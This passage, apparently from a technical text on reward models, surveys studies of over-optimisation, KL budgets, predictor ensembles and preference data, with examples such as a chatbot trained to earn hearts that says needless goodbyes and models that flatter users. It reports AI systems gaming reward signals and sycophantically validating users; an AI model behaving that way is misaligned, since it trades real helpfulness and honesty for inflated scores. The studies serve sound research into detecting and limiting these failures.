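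If every estimate has the same standard error, shrinkage changes the expected gain but not the choice. It can change the choice when some settings have more ratings than others. Suppose the average setting scores 58 and the true ratings have a standard deviation of 3. One setting averaged 64 over 400 ratings, and another averaged 66 over ten. After shrinkage, the first setting's estimate is 63.4 and the second's is 59.5, so the developer should prefer the first despite its lower raw score.

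Shrinkage corrects for random error of a known size, but not for a predictor that systematically overrates something, such as length or strong colours, because the winning candidates will tend to have more of it. To detect this bias, the developer needs new human ratings of the chosen setting and the current one. These ratings played no part in the choice, so the winner's curse does not affect them. Scoring new outputs with the same predictor is a weaker check because it repeats the predictor's systematic errors. This is why the test by 58 people in Zhang and colleagues' study is more convincing than the win rate from HPSv2.

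The test provides this protection only once. If the chosen setting fails and the developer tests the runner-up, then the next, until one passes, the test has become another round of selection, and the passing result will again be too high.

### Which accuracy test predicts success

Developers who use a reward model to pick answers or train a system usually choose the model by its accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons between answers where the better answer is already known. Whether choosing by accuracy works depends on what they use the model for.

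*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which have one good answer and three bad ones, and scored 113 reward models on it. It then used each reward model for best-of-16 selection. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question in seven other tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge, and the reward model picked one. The correlation between benchmark scores and results on these tests was 0.87. The selection formula predicts a high correlation because the gain is proportional to ρ when the candidates are the same. But most of the tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the benchmark predicts what people will like.

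The benchmark was a much poorer guide to training. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. Very low benchmark scores went with worse results, but reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced language models that performed about equally well. Some of the highest-scoring reward models gave much worse results because they were built from a different family of language model or trained on different prompts.

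Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer an explanation. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice. Training also depends on how far apart the scores are. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the language model is likely to write, training is slow, even if the order is perfect.

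They tested this on a small language model, Pythia-2.8B. Another reward model stood in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers and built one more by taking the true scores and squeezing them together without changing their order. Three of the six show the contrast:

| Reward model | Accuracy on the language model's own answers | Accuracy on answers from a public dataset | Variance of its scores |
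|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the language model's own answers | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Learned from the public dataset | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| True scores squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true score more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain after one pass through the training prompts correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the scores, but at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The correlations with accuracy were negative in large part because of the artificial reward model, which was built to be accurate and unhelpful. Accuracy mattered more in longer training runs, since with inaccurate reward models the true score levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

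The table also shows that accuracy on unrepresentative test answers can be misleading. The reward model with 76% accuracy on the public dataset had only 59% accuracy on the answers it would score during training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training language models. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on the language model being trained.

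Later studies also found that a reward model's benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts how much a language model improves when trained with it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The rank correlation between accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 for every language model and sometimes negative. They argue that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, although some are harmless. A wrong score for an answer that the language model almost never writes has hardly any effect. Underrating a mediocre answer that it writes often can even help, because training might otherwise settle on that answer. A revised accuracy measure that ignores some of the harmless mistakes usually predicted improvement better, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4.

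Some of the correlations were weak simply because the reward models were too similar. In *R-Align* (2026), accuracy had a correlation of only 0.37 with training results, but every reward model's accuracy was between 73% and 76%, and differences that small are hard to distinguish from noise. A score that also checked whether the reward model's written reasoning was sound had a correlation of 0.95. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between scores on the original RewardBench and training results, but only among the top reward models. The 113 reward models in Malik and colleagues' study covered a much wider range, which helps to explain the study's correlation of 0.87.

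Best-of-n selection does not always follow benchmark scores either. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks of how well reward models predict individual people's preferences. The benchmarks' rank correlations were 0.09, 0.09 and 0.26 with best-of-n results, and 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 with PPO results. These values are all multiples of 1/35, as they would be if the study ranked six reward models. With so few models, even the highest correlation could easily be due to chance.

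A single reward model can also become less useful as its accuracy rises. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained a language model to judge which of two short stories was better and saved copies of it during training. A copy with 79.2% accuracy was better for training a story-writing model than a later copy with 82.3%. The study also compared judges that reason in writing before choosing with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the judges that answered at once produced the better story-writing model in seven of eight comparisons.

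However, no person rated the new stories. The accuracy figures and final comparisons came from a larger judge, which was trained on Reddit votes and agreed with 79% of them. Like the smaller judges, it answered without reasoning, so it may have favoured the same kinds of stories. When a different AI judge compared a sample of the stories, those from training with the instant judges won only 42 of 80 comparisons. In one case, 94% of the stories that the larger judge rated highly began with the same line, which few readers would consider good writing.

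Nearly all of these studies measured success by another model's score or a test with fixed answers. They are good evidence that accuracy on a general benchmark is not enough to choose a reward model for training, but weaker evidence about what to use instead, because a measure that predicts another model's scores may not predict human ratings.

### Testing a predictor before acting on it

The safest test resembles the decision that the predictor will inform. For a developer choosing a setting, that suggests the following procedure:

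1. Decide what the choice is between. To pick a default for everybody, compare predicted and actual averages for whole versions of the system. To pick one of several answers, compare predictions and ratings for answers to the same prompt.
2. Hold out whole versions or settings, not just some of the ratings from each.
3. Collect new ratings at the proposed setting and on either side of it. If the proposal is at the edge of the tested range, extend the range and test there before going further.
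4. Estimate the gain with the selection formula or by shrinkage, and decide whether it is worth the cost of confirming.
5. Have new people compare the proposed setting with the current one, without knowing which is which.

If the predictor will be used for training, its accuracy should be measured on answers from the model to be trained. Even that accuracy may not predict how well the trained model will do, so it is better to choose by doing a short training run with each of the best few predictors and having people judge the resulting models' answers.

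The fourth step can save a lot of work. If the assistant's current warmth is 0, the predicted gain from moving to 0.29 is 0.6 points. With scores that have a standard deviation of 20, an experiment would need over 18,000 people at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain that small, so the developer may as well keep the current setting. If the current warmth is −0.5, the predicted gain is 4.3 points, and about 340 people at each setting would be enough.

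## Training a model against a predictor

Training a language model on a predictor's score adjusts billions of numbers, whereas Zhang and colleagues searched over five, trying about 130 combinations, when they tuned an image generator's schedule. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the predictor scores them, and the training software changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The software repeats this thousands of times, starting each round with the model the previous round produced.

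The answers therefore drift away from the ones people rated. If longer answers were usually better among the rated ones, the predictor may keep giving higher scores for length even when answers are ten times longer than any that people saw. A search over a few settings might never produce such an answer, but training tends to find it, because any overrated answer that turns up becomes more common in the next round. The image generators trained on HPSv2 ended up with saturated colours in this way.

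### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on P[Love], their predictor of heart reactions, and then measured users' actual heart reactions in a live test. They chose heart reactions because these were common enough to learn from, had a clear meaning, and were more closely associated with users staying active than thumbs-up reactions were.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a heart, so the researchers assembled a million examples in which 10% had one. Each example included the reply and up to ten turns of conversation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to estimate the chance that a reply would receive a heart. On 5,000 later conversations, the model scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. However, it was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve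 only the chatbot's tone.

They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness predictor with a weight of 0.7 and a safety predictor with a weight of 0.3, both fitted to judgements by expert annotators. The versions differed in the weight given to P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and the software trained it towards the highest-scoring one. Training ran for roughly 10,000 steps of 128 examples each.

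| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in predicted hearts | – | +18% | +33% |
| Change in real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gain in hearts is real but small in absolute terms. At a starting rate of 0.1%, a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% interval for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 0.7% to 19% for the moderate one. These intervals are calculated as if every message were independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and some users probably leave far more hearts than others. The true uncertainty is therefore larger, and the moderate version's gain might not be significant.

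Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but this score has no natural zero either. Because the helpfulness predictor is a Bradley–Terry model, differences in its score can be converted into preference rates. The 0.25 gap between the baseline and the aggressive version corresponds to people preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. This too is a prediction, since the scores come from the helpfulness predictor and not from new ratings.

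### Why a correlation of 0.95 missed the goodbyes

Users often leave a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to receive one as an average message. The chatbot usually said goodbye in those conversations because the user was leaving, but a model trained on P[Love] can say it at any time. In one example, the user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it was nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the aggressive version said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on P[Love] also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

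The correlation of 0.95 between P[Love]'s average scores and hearts in live tests did not reveal this problem. It was measured on ten versions that nobody had trained to earn hearts, so needless goodbyes were probably rare in all of them. If "bye" appeared in under 1% of their messages, as it did in the baseline, even a large error in scoring goodbyes would hardly have changed a version's average over 10,000 prompts. Such an error matters only once training has made the overrated messages common.

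The correlation also measured only how well P[Love] forecast hearts. After training, P[Love] still forecast them roughly, with predicted hearts rising by 33% and real hearts by 28%. The needless goodbyes made conversations worse in a way that hearts do not measure, so even a correlation of 1 would not have ruled them out.

The goodbyes probably contributed little to the gain. The share of messages containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 points. Most of the rest presumably came from the more cheerful tone that the researchers noticed when they read the replies. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

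### A predicted win rate that was too high

In one case from a later Meta project, the predictor's score rose but measures of users' behaviour got worse. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main predictors learned from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Before each release, the team calculated how often a predictor scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. A week-long A/B test then measured breadth, which reflects how regularly people used the characters, and depth, the amount of use among people who used them at all.

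A predictor trained on users' conversations gave version 12 a win rate of 70.7%, well above the usual 50–65%. But in the live test, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth barely changed. A second predictor, trained on conversations from internal testing, had given version 12 a win rate of only 43.7%, which was a warning sign. The new version also used far more emoji.

The team now treats disagreement between the two predictors as a sign of trouble and tries to keep predicted win rates below 65%. Engagement rose again with the next three versions. The evidence for the 65% limit is weak, though, because it comes from one failure, and the team changed its annotation guidelines and data to reduce emoji at the same time.

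Nie and colleagues also tried predictors of users' reactions but decided not to use them directly as rewards in reinforcement learning. Users tended to give thumbs-ups, like hearts, at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common. They also tended to give them after the final answer rather than after a clarifying question, so the predictor gave higher scores to long answers than to useful questions. The team therefore used these predictors only to help select examples for the model to imitate.

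### KL divergence as a budget

Limiting over-optimisation requires some measure of how far training has moved the model. The usual one is KL divergence:

KL = average of log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

The average is over answers that the trained model writes, and the logarithm is natural. If the trained model is ten times as likely as the original to write each of its answers, KL is log 10, or 2.3. A developer can set a maximum KL, or subtract a penalty from the predictor's score during training:

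reward = predicted score − β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Best-of-n selection also moves the distribution of answers, even though the model itself does not change. The standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0.64 for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

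KL measures every change in the same way, whether or not it matters to users, so a bad change can add very little KL. Raising the share of messages that contain "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8%, with nothing else changed, gives a KL of 0.017, which is under 3% of the KL from choosing the best of four answers. A KL limit tight enough to prevent this increase would therefore also prevent almost any improvement.

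### How the true score rises and then falls

To find out how far a developer can safely go, one would have to collect human ratings at many stages of training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a large "gold" reward model whose scores counted as the truth by definition. It had 6 billion parameters. The experiment had three steps:

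1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and marked the one with the higher score as preferred, which produced 100,000 comparisons.
2. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train smaller predictors, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
3. They optimised a language model against each predictor and tracked the gold score as KL increased.

The predictor's own score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, the gain in gold score was approximately

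- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. This β is not the weight on the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score at d = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25. This means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more would lower the gold score.

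Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then checked that it held for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning used much more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so a safe KL for one method is a poor guide to a safe KL for the other.

The fall in the gold score is more informative than the slowdown. If the predictor's errors were random and followed a bell curve, as in the simplest version of the optimiser's curse, the gold score would rise more slowly than the predicted score but never fall. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the predictor's training data, for which the relationship between features and quality no longer holds.

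Larger predictors and more comparisons both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, predictors of every size were hardly better than chance. Over-optimisation was no worse with a 6-billion-parameter language model than with a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL, but Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes. They also warned that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a predictor, which they thought the models of 2022 could not do.

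### How much more data helps

The curves of 2022 did not include a clear rule for how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If the true scores of answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K). The smaller of log M and K limits the gain, so increasing only the larger one does not improve it.

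The limit from K applies even to someone who knows every true score. A standard inequality says that, for any positive number t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. The lowest value of this expression is σ√(2K), at t = √(2K)/σ. Best-of-n with a perfect predictor comes close to this limit:

| Answers to choose from | KL | Limit on the gain, in units of σ | Gain with a perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
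| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

M limits the gain because it limits how many answers the data cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to the current prompt. In this model, the data contain no information about other answers, so choosing one of those brings no gain on average. The developer is in effect choosing the best of about 2pM answers, and the best of N draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

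Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get reasonably close to the limit. One way is to compare every pair among √(2M) answers, then pick the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt. For example, 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank about 775 answers completely. With a large budget and plenty of data, this method achieves at least about 70% of the maximum gain. If the comparisons are noisy but there are enough of them, ranking the answers by their share of wins works almost as well.

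The theory also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM). With a million comparisons and a p of 1 in 1,000, that is 6.9, roughly the KL divergence produced by picking the best of 2,700 answers. In practice nobody knows p, so the formula is more useful for showing how the budget should grow with the data than for setting the budget itself.

When data is the limiting factor, collecting more ratings raises the gain slowly. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M, which means raising M to about its fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, should raise the gain by only 40%.

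To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained predictors with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each predictor then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score it reached. The formula a + b√(log M) had an R² of 97–99% with noise-free comparisons and about 95–96% when noise had changed a third of them. Formulas in which the gain grew in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse.

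The evidence is strong for diminishing returns but weaker for the fourth power. The fitted formula includes a constant, a, which the rule leaves out. For the smallest predictor, a formula based on log M fitted about as well as √(log M), and under that formula doubling the gain would only require squaring M. The researchers increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, from 2 to 1,000, so the results combine the effect of more comparisons with the effect of more varied ones.

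The experiments used no human raters. They selected or reweighted answers that an unchanged model had already written, rather than training a language model on the predictors' scores. They also used the gold score to find the best place to stop, which a developer cannot do without collecting new ratings.

### Limiting how far the model moves

A KL penalty is the most common remedy for over-optimisation, but in these experiments it had little effect beyond that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues found that, for a given KL, the gold score was the same with or without a penalty. In a similar experiment, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) found that a penalty alone could prevent over-optimisation, but only when it was large enough to noticeably reduce the final gold score.

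In theory, a KL limit can fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can happen when the predictor's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the chance of an error greater than x points is 1/x². The predictor then overrates one answer in a million by more than 1,000 points. If training makes such answers one in a hundred, the average predicted score rises by at least 10 points for a KL of just 0.08. Training could produce the same rise with a KL of 0.00015 by favouring even rarer answers, overrated by more than a million points. The other answers stay the same, so the true average hardly changes. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, a KL of 0.08 could raise the average error by at most 0.4 points.

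The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two open reward models mostly appeared light-tailed. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting, since a model that used the best one 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points at a KL divergence of 13. They prove that if errors are light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, a KL penalty allows large true gains. But errors are often related to quality, and future predictors may have heavier tails.

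Capping the reward is one way to prevent extreme scores from dominating. In *PAR*, the method in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), the reward is the predicted probability that people would prefer the answer to a reference answer. An answer that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one that scores 1,000 points above it gets almost exactly 1, so the model gains very little by finding answers with extremely high scores. A cap doesn't help with moderate errors in the predictor, such as a slight preference for goodbyes.

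### Combining several predictors

If several predictors make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one predictor's mistake is unlikely to get an inflated score from the others. Coste and colleagues trained five predictors on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus λ times the variance, which penalises disagreement.

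Suppose the five predictors score one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, and another answer 4 every time. The first answer has the higher mean, 4.2 to 4, because of the single 9. The second has the higher minimum, 4 to 3, and the higher penalised mean, 4 to 1.3 with a λ of 0.5.

A larger reward model again served as the gold standard. All three combinations raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single predictor when used to choose the best of 12,500 answers. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons, the improvement was up to about 75%, although the plain mean still led to over-optimisation. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious combinations reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when used with a small KL penalty. This penalty was a twentieth of the size needed with a single predictor and did not noticeably reduce performance.

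Combining predictors cannot correct a mistake they all make. For example, all eight speech predictors ranked natural 16 kHz speech too low. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, a model trained on it approaches the model that is best according to the predictors' shared, biased score.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining predictors worked better when they had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in their final training. But even the separately pretrained predictors shared some errors that the language model exploited. Five copies of P[Love] would presumably all learn to associate goodbyes with hearts, because that association is in the data.

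### Adding other objectives

A different kind of predictor can penalise behaviour that the main one does not detect, but the balance between them matters, as Meta's results show. Lowering the weight on P[Love] from 0.3 to 0.1 reduced the gain in hearts by about two thirds and the loss in helpfulness by nearly three quarters. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly. The moderate version did not, but the share of its messages containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

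The way Han and colleagues combined the objectives may have made the goodbyes harder to prevent. Each predictor had its own set of prompts, and the helpfulness predictor did not score answers to the P[Love] prompts, so it could not directly penalise unnecessary goodbyes in those answers. The researchers suggest rewarding a high P[Love] score only when the helpfulness score is also high. This might discourage goodbyes except when the user is leaving, but they did not test it.

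Hiding a feature from the predictor may not stop the model from producing more of it. Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from replies before the predictor scored them, but the average reply still went from 0.2 to 0.48 emoji over 120 training steps. They think the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The predictor may also have favoured an enthusiastic style that tends to come with emoji. They now clean up the training prompts as well and track features such as length and emoji throughout training.

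### Collecting fresh ratings

The most direct remedy is to have people rate the trained model's answers, refit the predictor and train again. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning predicts the benefit. If the developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new predictor for each, the final gold score should rise by

β × d × log k

The second round adds more than the fourth. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, so it is only a rough guide.

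Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In the first round, the gold score fell below its starting point once KL exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

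Training each new predictor on all the comparisons from every round worked best. The improvement did not come only from having more data, because later predictors did much better than the first even when they were trained on no more comparisons. This was true whether those comparisons came only from the latest round or were sampled from every round, though sampling from every round worked slightly better.

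Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by starting each round from the original model and training it against the improved predictor. When they continued from the previous round's model, badly over-optimised models usually did not recover, even with a better predictor. A developer should therefore keep a copy of the original model.

A predictor can go out of date within a month. For Meta's AI characters, a predictor trained on comparisons up to September 2024 chose the preferred reply 72.5% of the time on September's data, but 57.2% of the time on October's. On replies that annotators judged while chatting with a character themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is close to chance. A predictor also trained on the October data scored 72.1% and 64.4% on the two kinds of October comparison. Changes in the model may not explain the whole decline, since the topics of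 conversation could also have changed.

Live users also responded better when the training prompts were recent. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from older versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The test changed the prompts, not the ratings, so it supports the case for fresh ratings only indirectly. But it measured what real users did, which the experiments with gold models cannot do.

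## When higher ratings do not mean better answers

New ratings can correct a predictor that no longer matches how people would rate answers, but they don't help when people rate bad answers highly, as the programmers who agreed with GitHub Copilot's wrong verdicts did. Researchers have studied this problem most closely in medical advice, where mistakes can be hard to spot, and in flattery, a fault that raters enjoy.

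### Clinicians' preferences and medical safety

In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether clinicians' preferences are a good guide to the safety of medical answers. Clinicians should be better than most people at spotting dangerous ones. The researchers used 26,804 blind comparisons between answers from 13 language models, which more than 700 clinicians had made on an online platform called MOOVE. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to 2 on qualities such as harmlessness and accuracy. A score of −1 or −2 counted as a failure, meaning the answer could mislead or harm.

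The model that clinicians preferred most often, GPT-OSS-120B, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, the highest rate of any model listed. But the second and third most preferred, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-Chat, had two of the three lowest rates, at 7.2% and 5.0%. Elhassan and colleagues describe the association between preference and safety as negative and report a correlation of −0.61 between models' preference ranking and their failure rates. However, the figures they list for 12 models give a correlation of −0.06 between preference score and failure rate. Even a correlation near zero would mean that the preference ranking does not help identify a safe model.

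The models did not all answer the same questions, however, so neither correlation is easy to interpret. Only models that can read images received heart traces (ECGs), for example, and 87% of the answers about those failed on accuracy. A fairer test looks at single comparisons in which the same clinician chose between two answers and scored both. There were about 5,200 of these:

| Quality | Preferred answer scored higher | Same score | Preferred answer scored lower |
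|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that 46% of votes favoured an answer that was no safer than the other, but in most of these votes the clinician had scored the two answers equally for harmlessness. When the scores differed, the clinician preferred the safer answer 93% of the time. This is much better than the paper's title suggests, although a clinician who liked an answer overall may have scored it generously on everything. The more serious limitation is that a vote between two harmful answers still produces a winner, so a model can win often and still give many harmful answers.

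Length may explain part of the gap. Preferred answers tended to be longer, but longer answers failed on harmlessness about 50% of the time, compared with 23% for shorter ones. Models' preference scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.62 among short answers, but at only 0.01 among long ones. Long answers may have been responses to harder questions, since failures were also more common when the question was long. These failure rates are higher than the overall rate for any single model, so they probably come from a different selection of the data.

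Elhassan and colleagues also used regression to predict the votes. Differences in harmlessness and accuracy gave a pseudo-R² (a version of R² for choices) of 0.55, while differences in length, clarity and completeness gave 0.59. They conclude that surface features slightly outweigh safety. But all the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. It is also odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can be dangerous.

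### Flattery in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used regression to test whether people's preferences reward sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-4 compared the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset, on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. The regression had the same form as those fitted to Arena votes, but without terms for the strength of each model. It predicted the preferred answer in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

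In a second test, crowdworkers compared two answers to a user who had stated a misconception, one that explained the mistake and one that agreed persuasively. They usually chose the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They could not look anything up. None of them held the misconception, so users who did might have been even easier to persuade.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with false claims from agreement with true ones, which the 2023 regression did not do. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

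| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, people only weakly prefer agreement. When two answers in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena differed in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time. In Community Alignment, which collected comparisons from people in five countries, it won 52% of the time. In HH-RLHF, people favoured agreement much more when the user's factual claim was valid than when a moral claim was invalid, which is mostly what a developer would want.

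Chatbot Arena is the worrying exception, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims. The smallest groups in the analysis have just over 100 comparisons, so their figures could be off by about 13 points either way. Unlike the 2023 regression, the analysis also did not hold other qualities constant, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were better in other ways.

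The two studies suggest that raters modestly favour agreement, and that how much they favour it depends on who is voting and on what. Even a modest preference can matter when a model is trained on it for thousands of steps.

### How flattering advice affects people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average.

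They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives to a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On scales from 1 to 7, those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A reward model trained on their ratings would correctly predict that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side.

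In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in conflicts where the Reddit forum had blamed the person asking, and flattery had even larger effects on how right they felt. Neither the advice's style (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (human or AI) significantly affected their judgements. Making the chatbot less friendly would therefore probably not be enough to solve the problem.

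The experiments compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one that disapproved, and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference in ratings may come from people disliking criticism rather than liking flattery. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments measured intentions right after one conversation, so we don't know whether people went on to repair fewer relationships.

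### Fine-tuning on people's ratings

*PRISM-X* measured what happens when a model learns directly from ratings. The researchers invited participants in the original PRISM study back after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. Three were versions of Llama 3.1 8B:

- the standard model
- a version trained on all PRISM participants' ratings pooled together
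- a version trained on the same ratings that also learned a short code for each person, made of numbers placed before the prompt

The fourth was a standard Llama model, with 8 or 70 billion parameters, that had a description of the participant in its instructions. Both trained versions learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones without using a separate reward model.

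On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points above the standard model and the personal version 5.8 points above it. Learning each person's tastes therefore added only 1.5 points to the gain from pooled ratings. The chatbot with written instructions scored 3.6 points below the standard model, mostly because its replies were shorter. When people ranked the four chatbots after talking to them, the personal and pooled versions did not differ significantly.

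Training also changed the replies in ways that the ratings alone do not reveal. GPT-5.4 scored the replies for several traits from 1 to 10, and the researchers then estimated how each trait related to people's ratings with the other traits and length held constant:

| Trait | Change with training on ratings | Difference in rating per extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | +0.46 | +4.9 |
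| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.1 |

First replies grew by 71 characters, from roughly 300, and each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose the reply. Adjusting for length left the personal version with a significant advantage over the standard model but removed much of the pooled version's lead.

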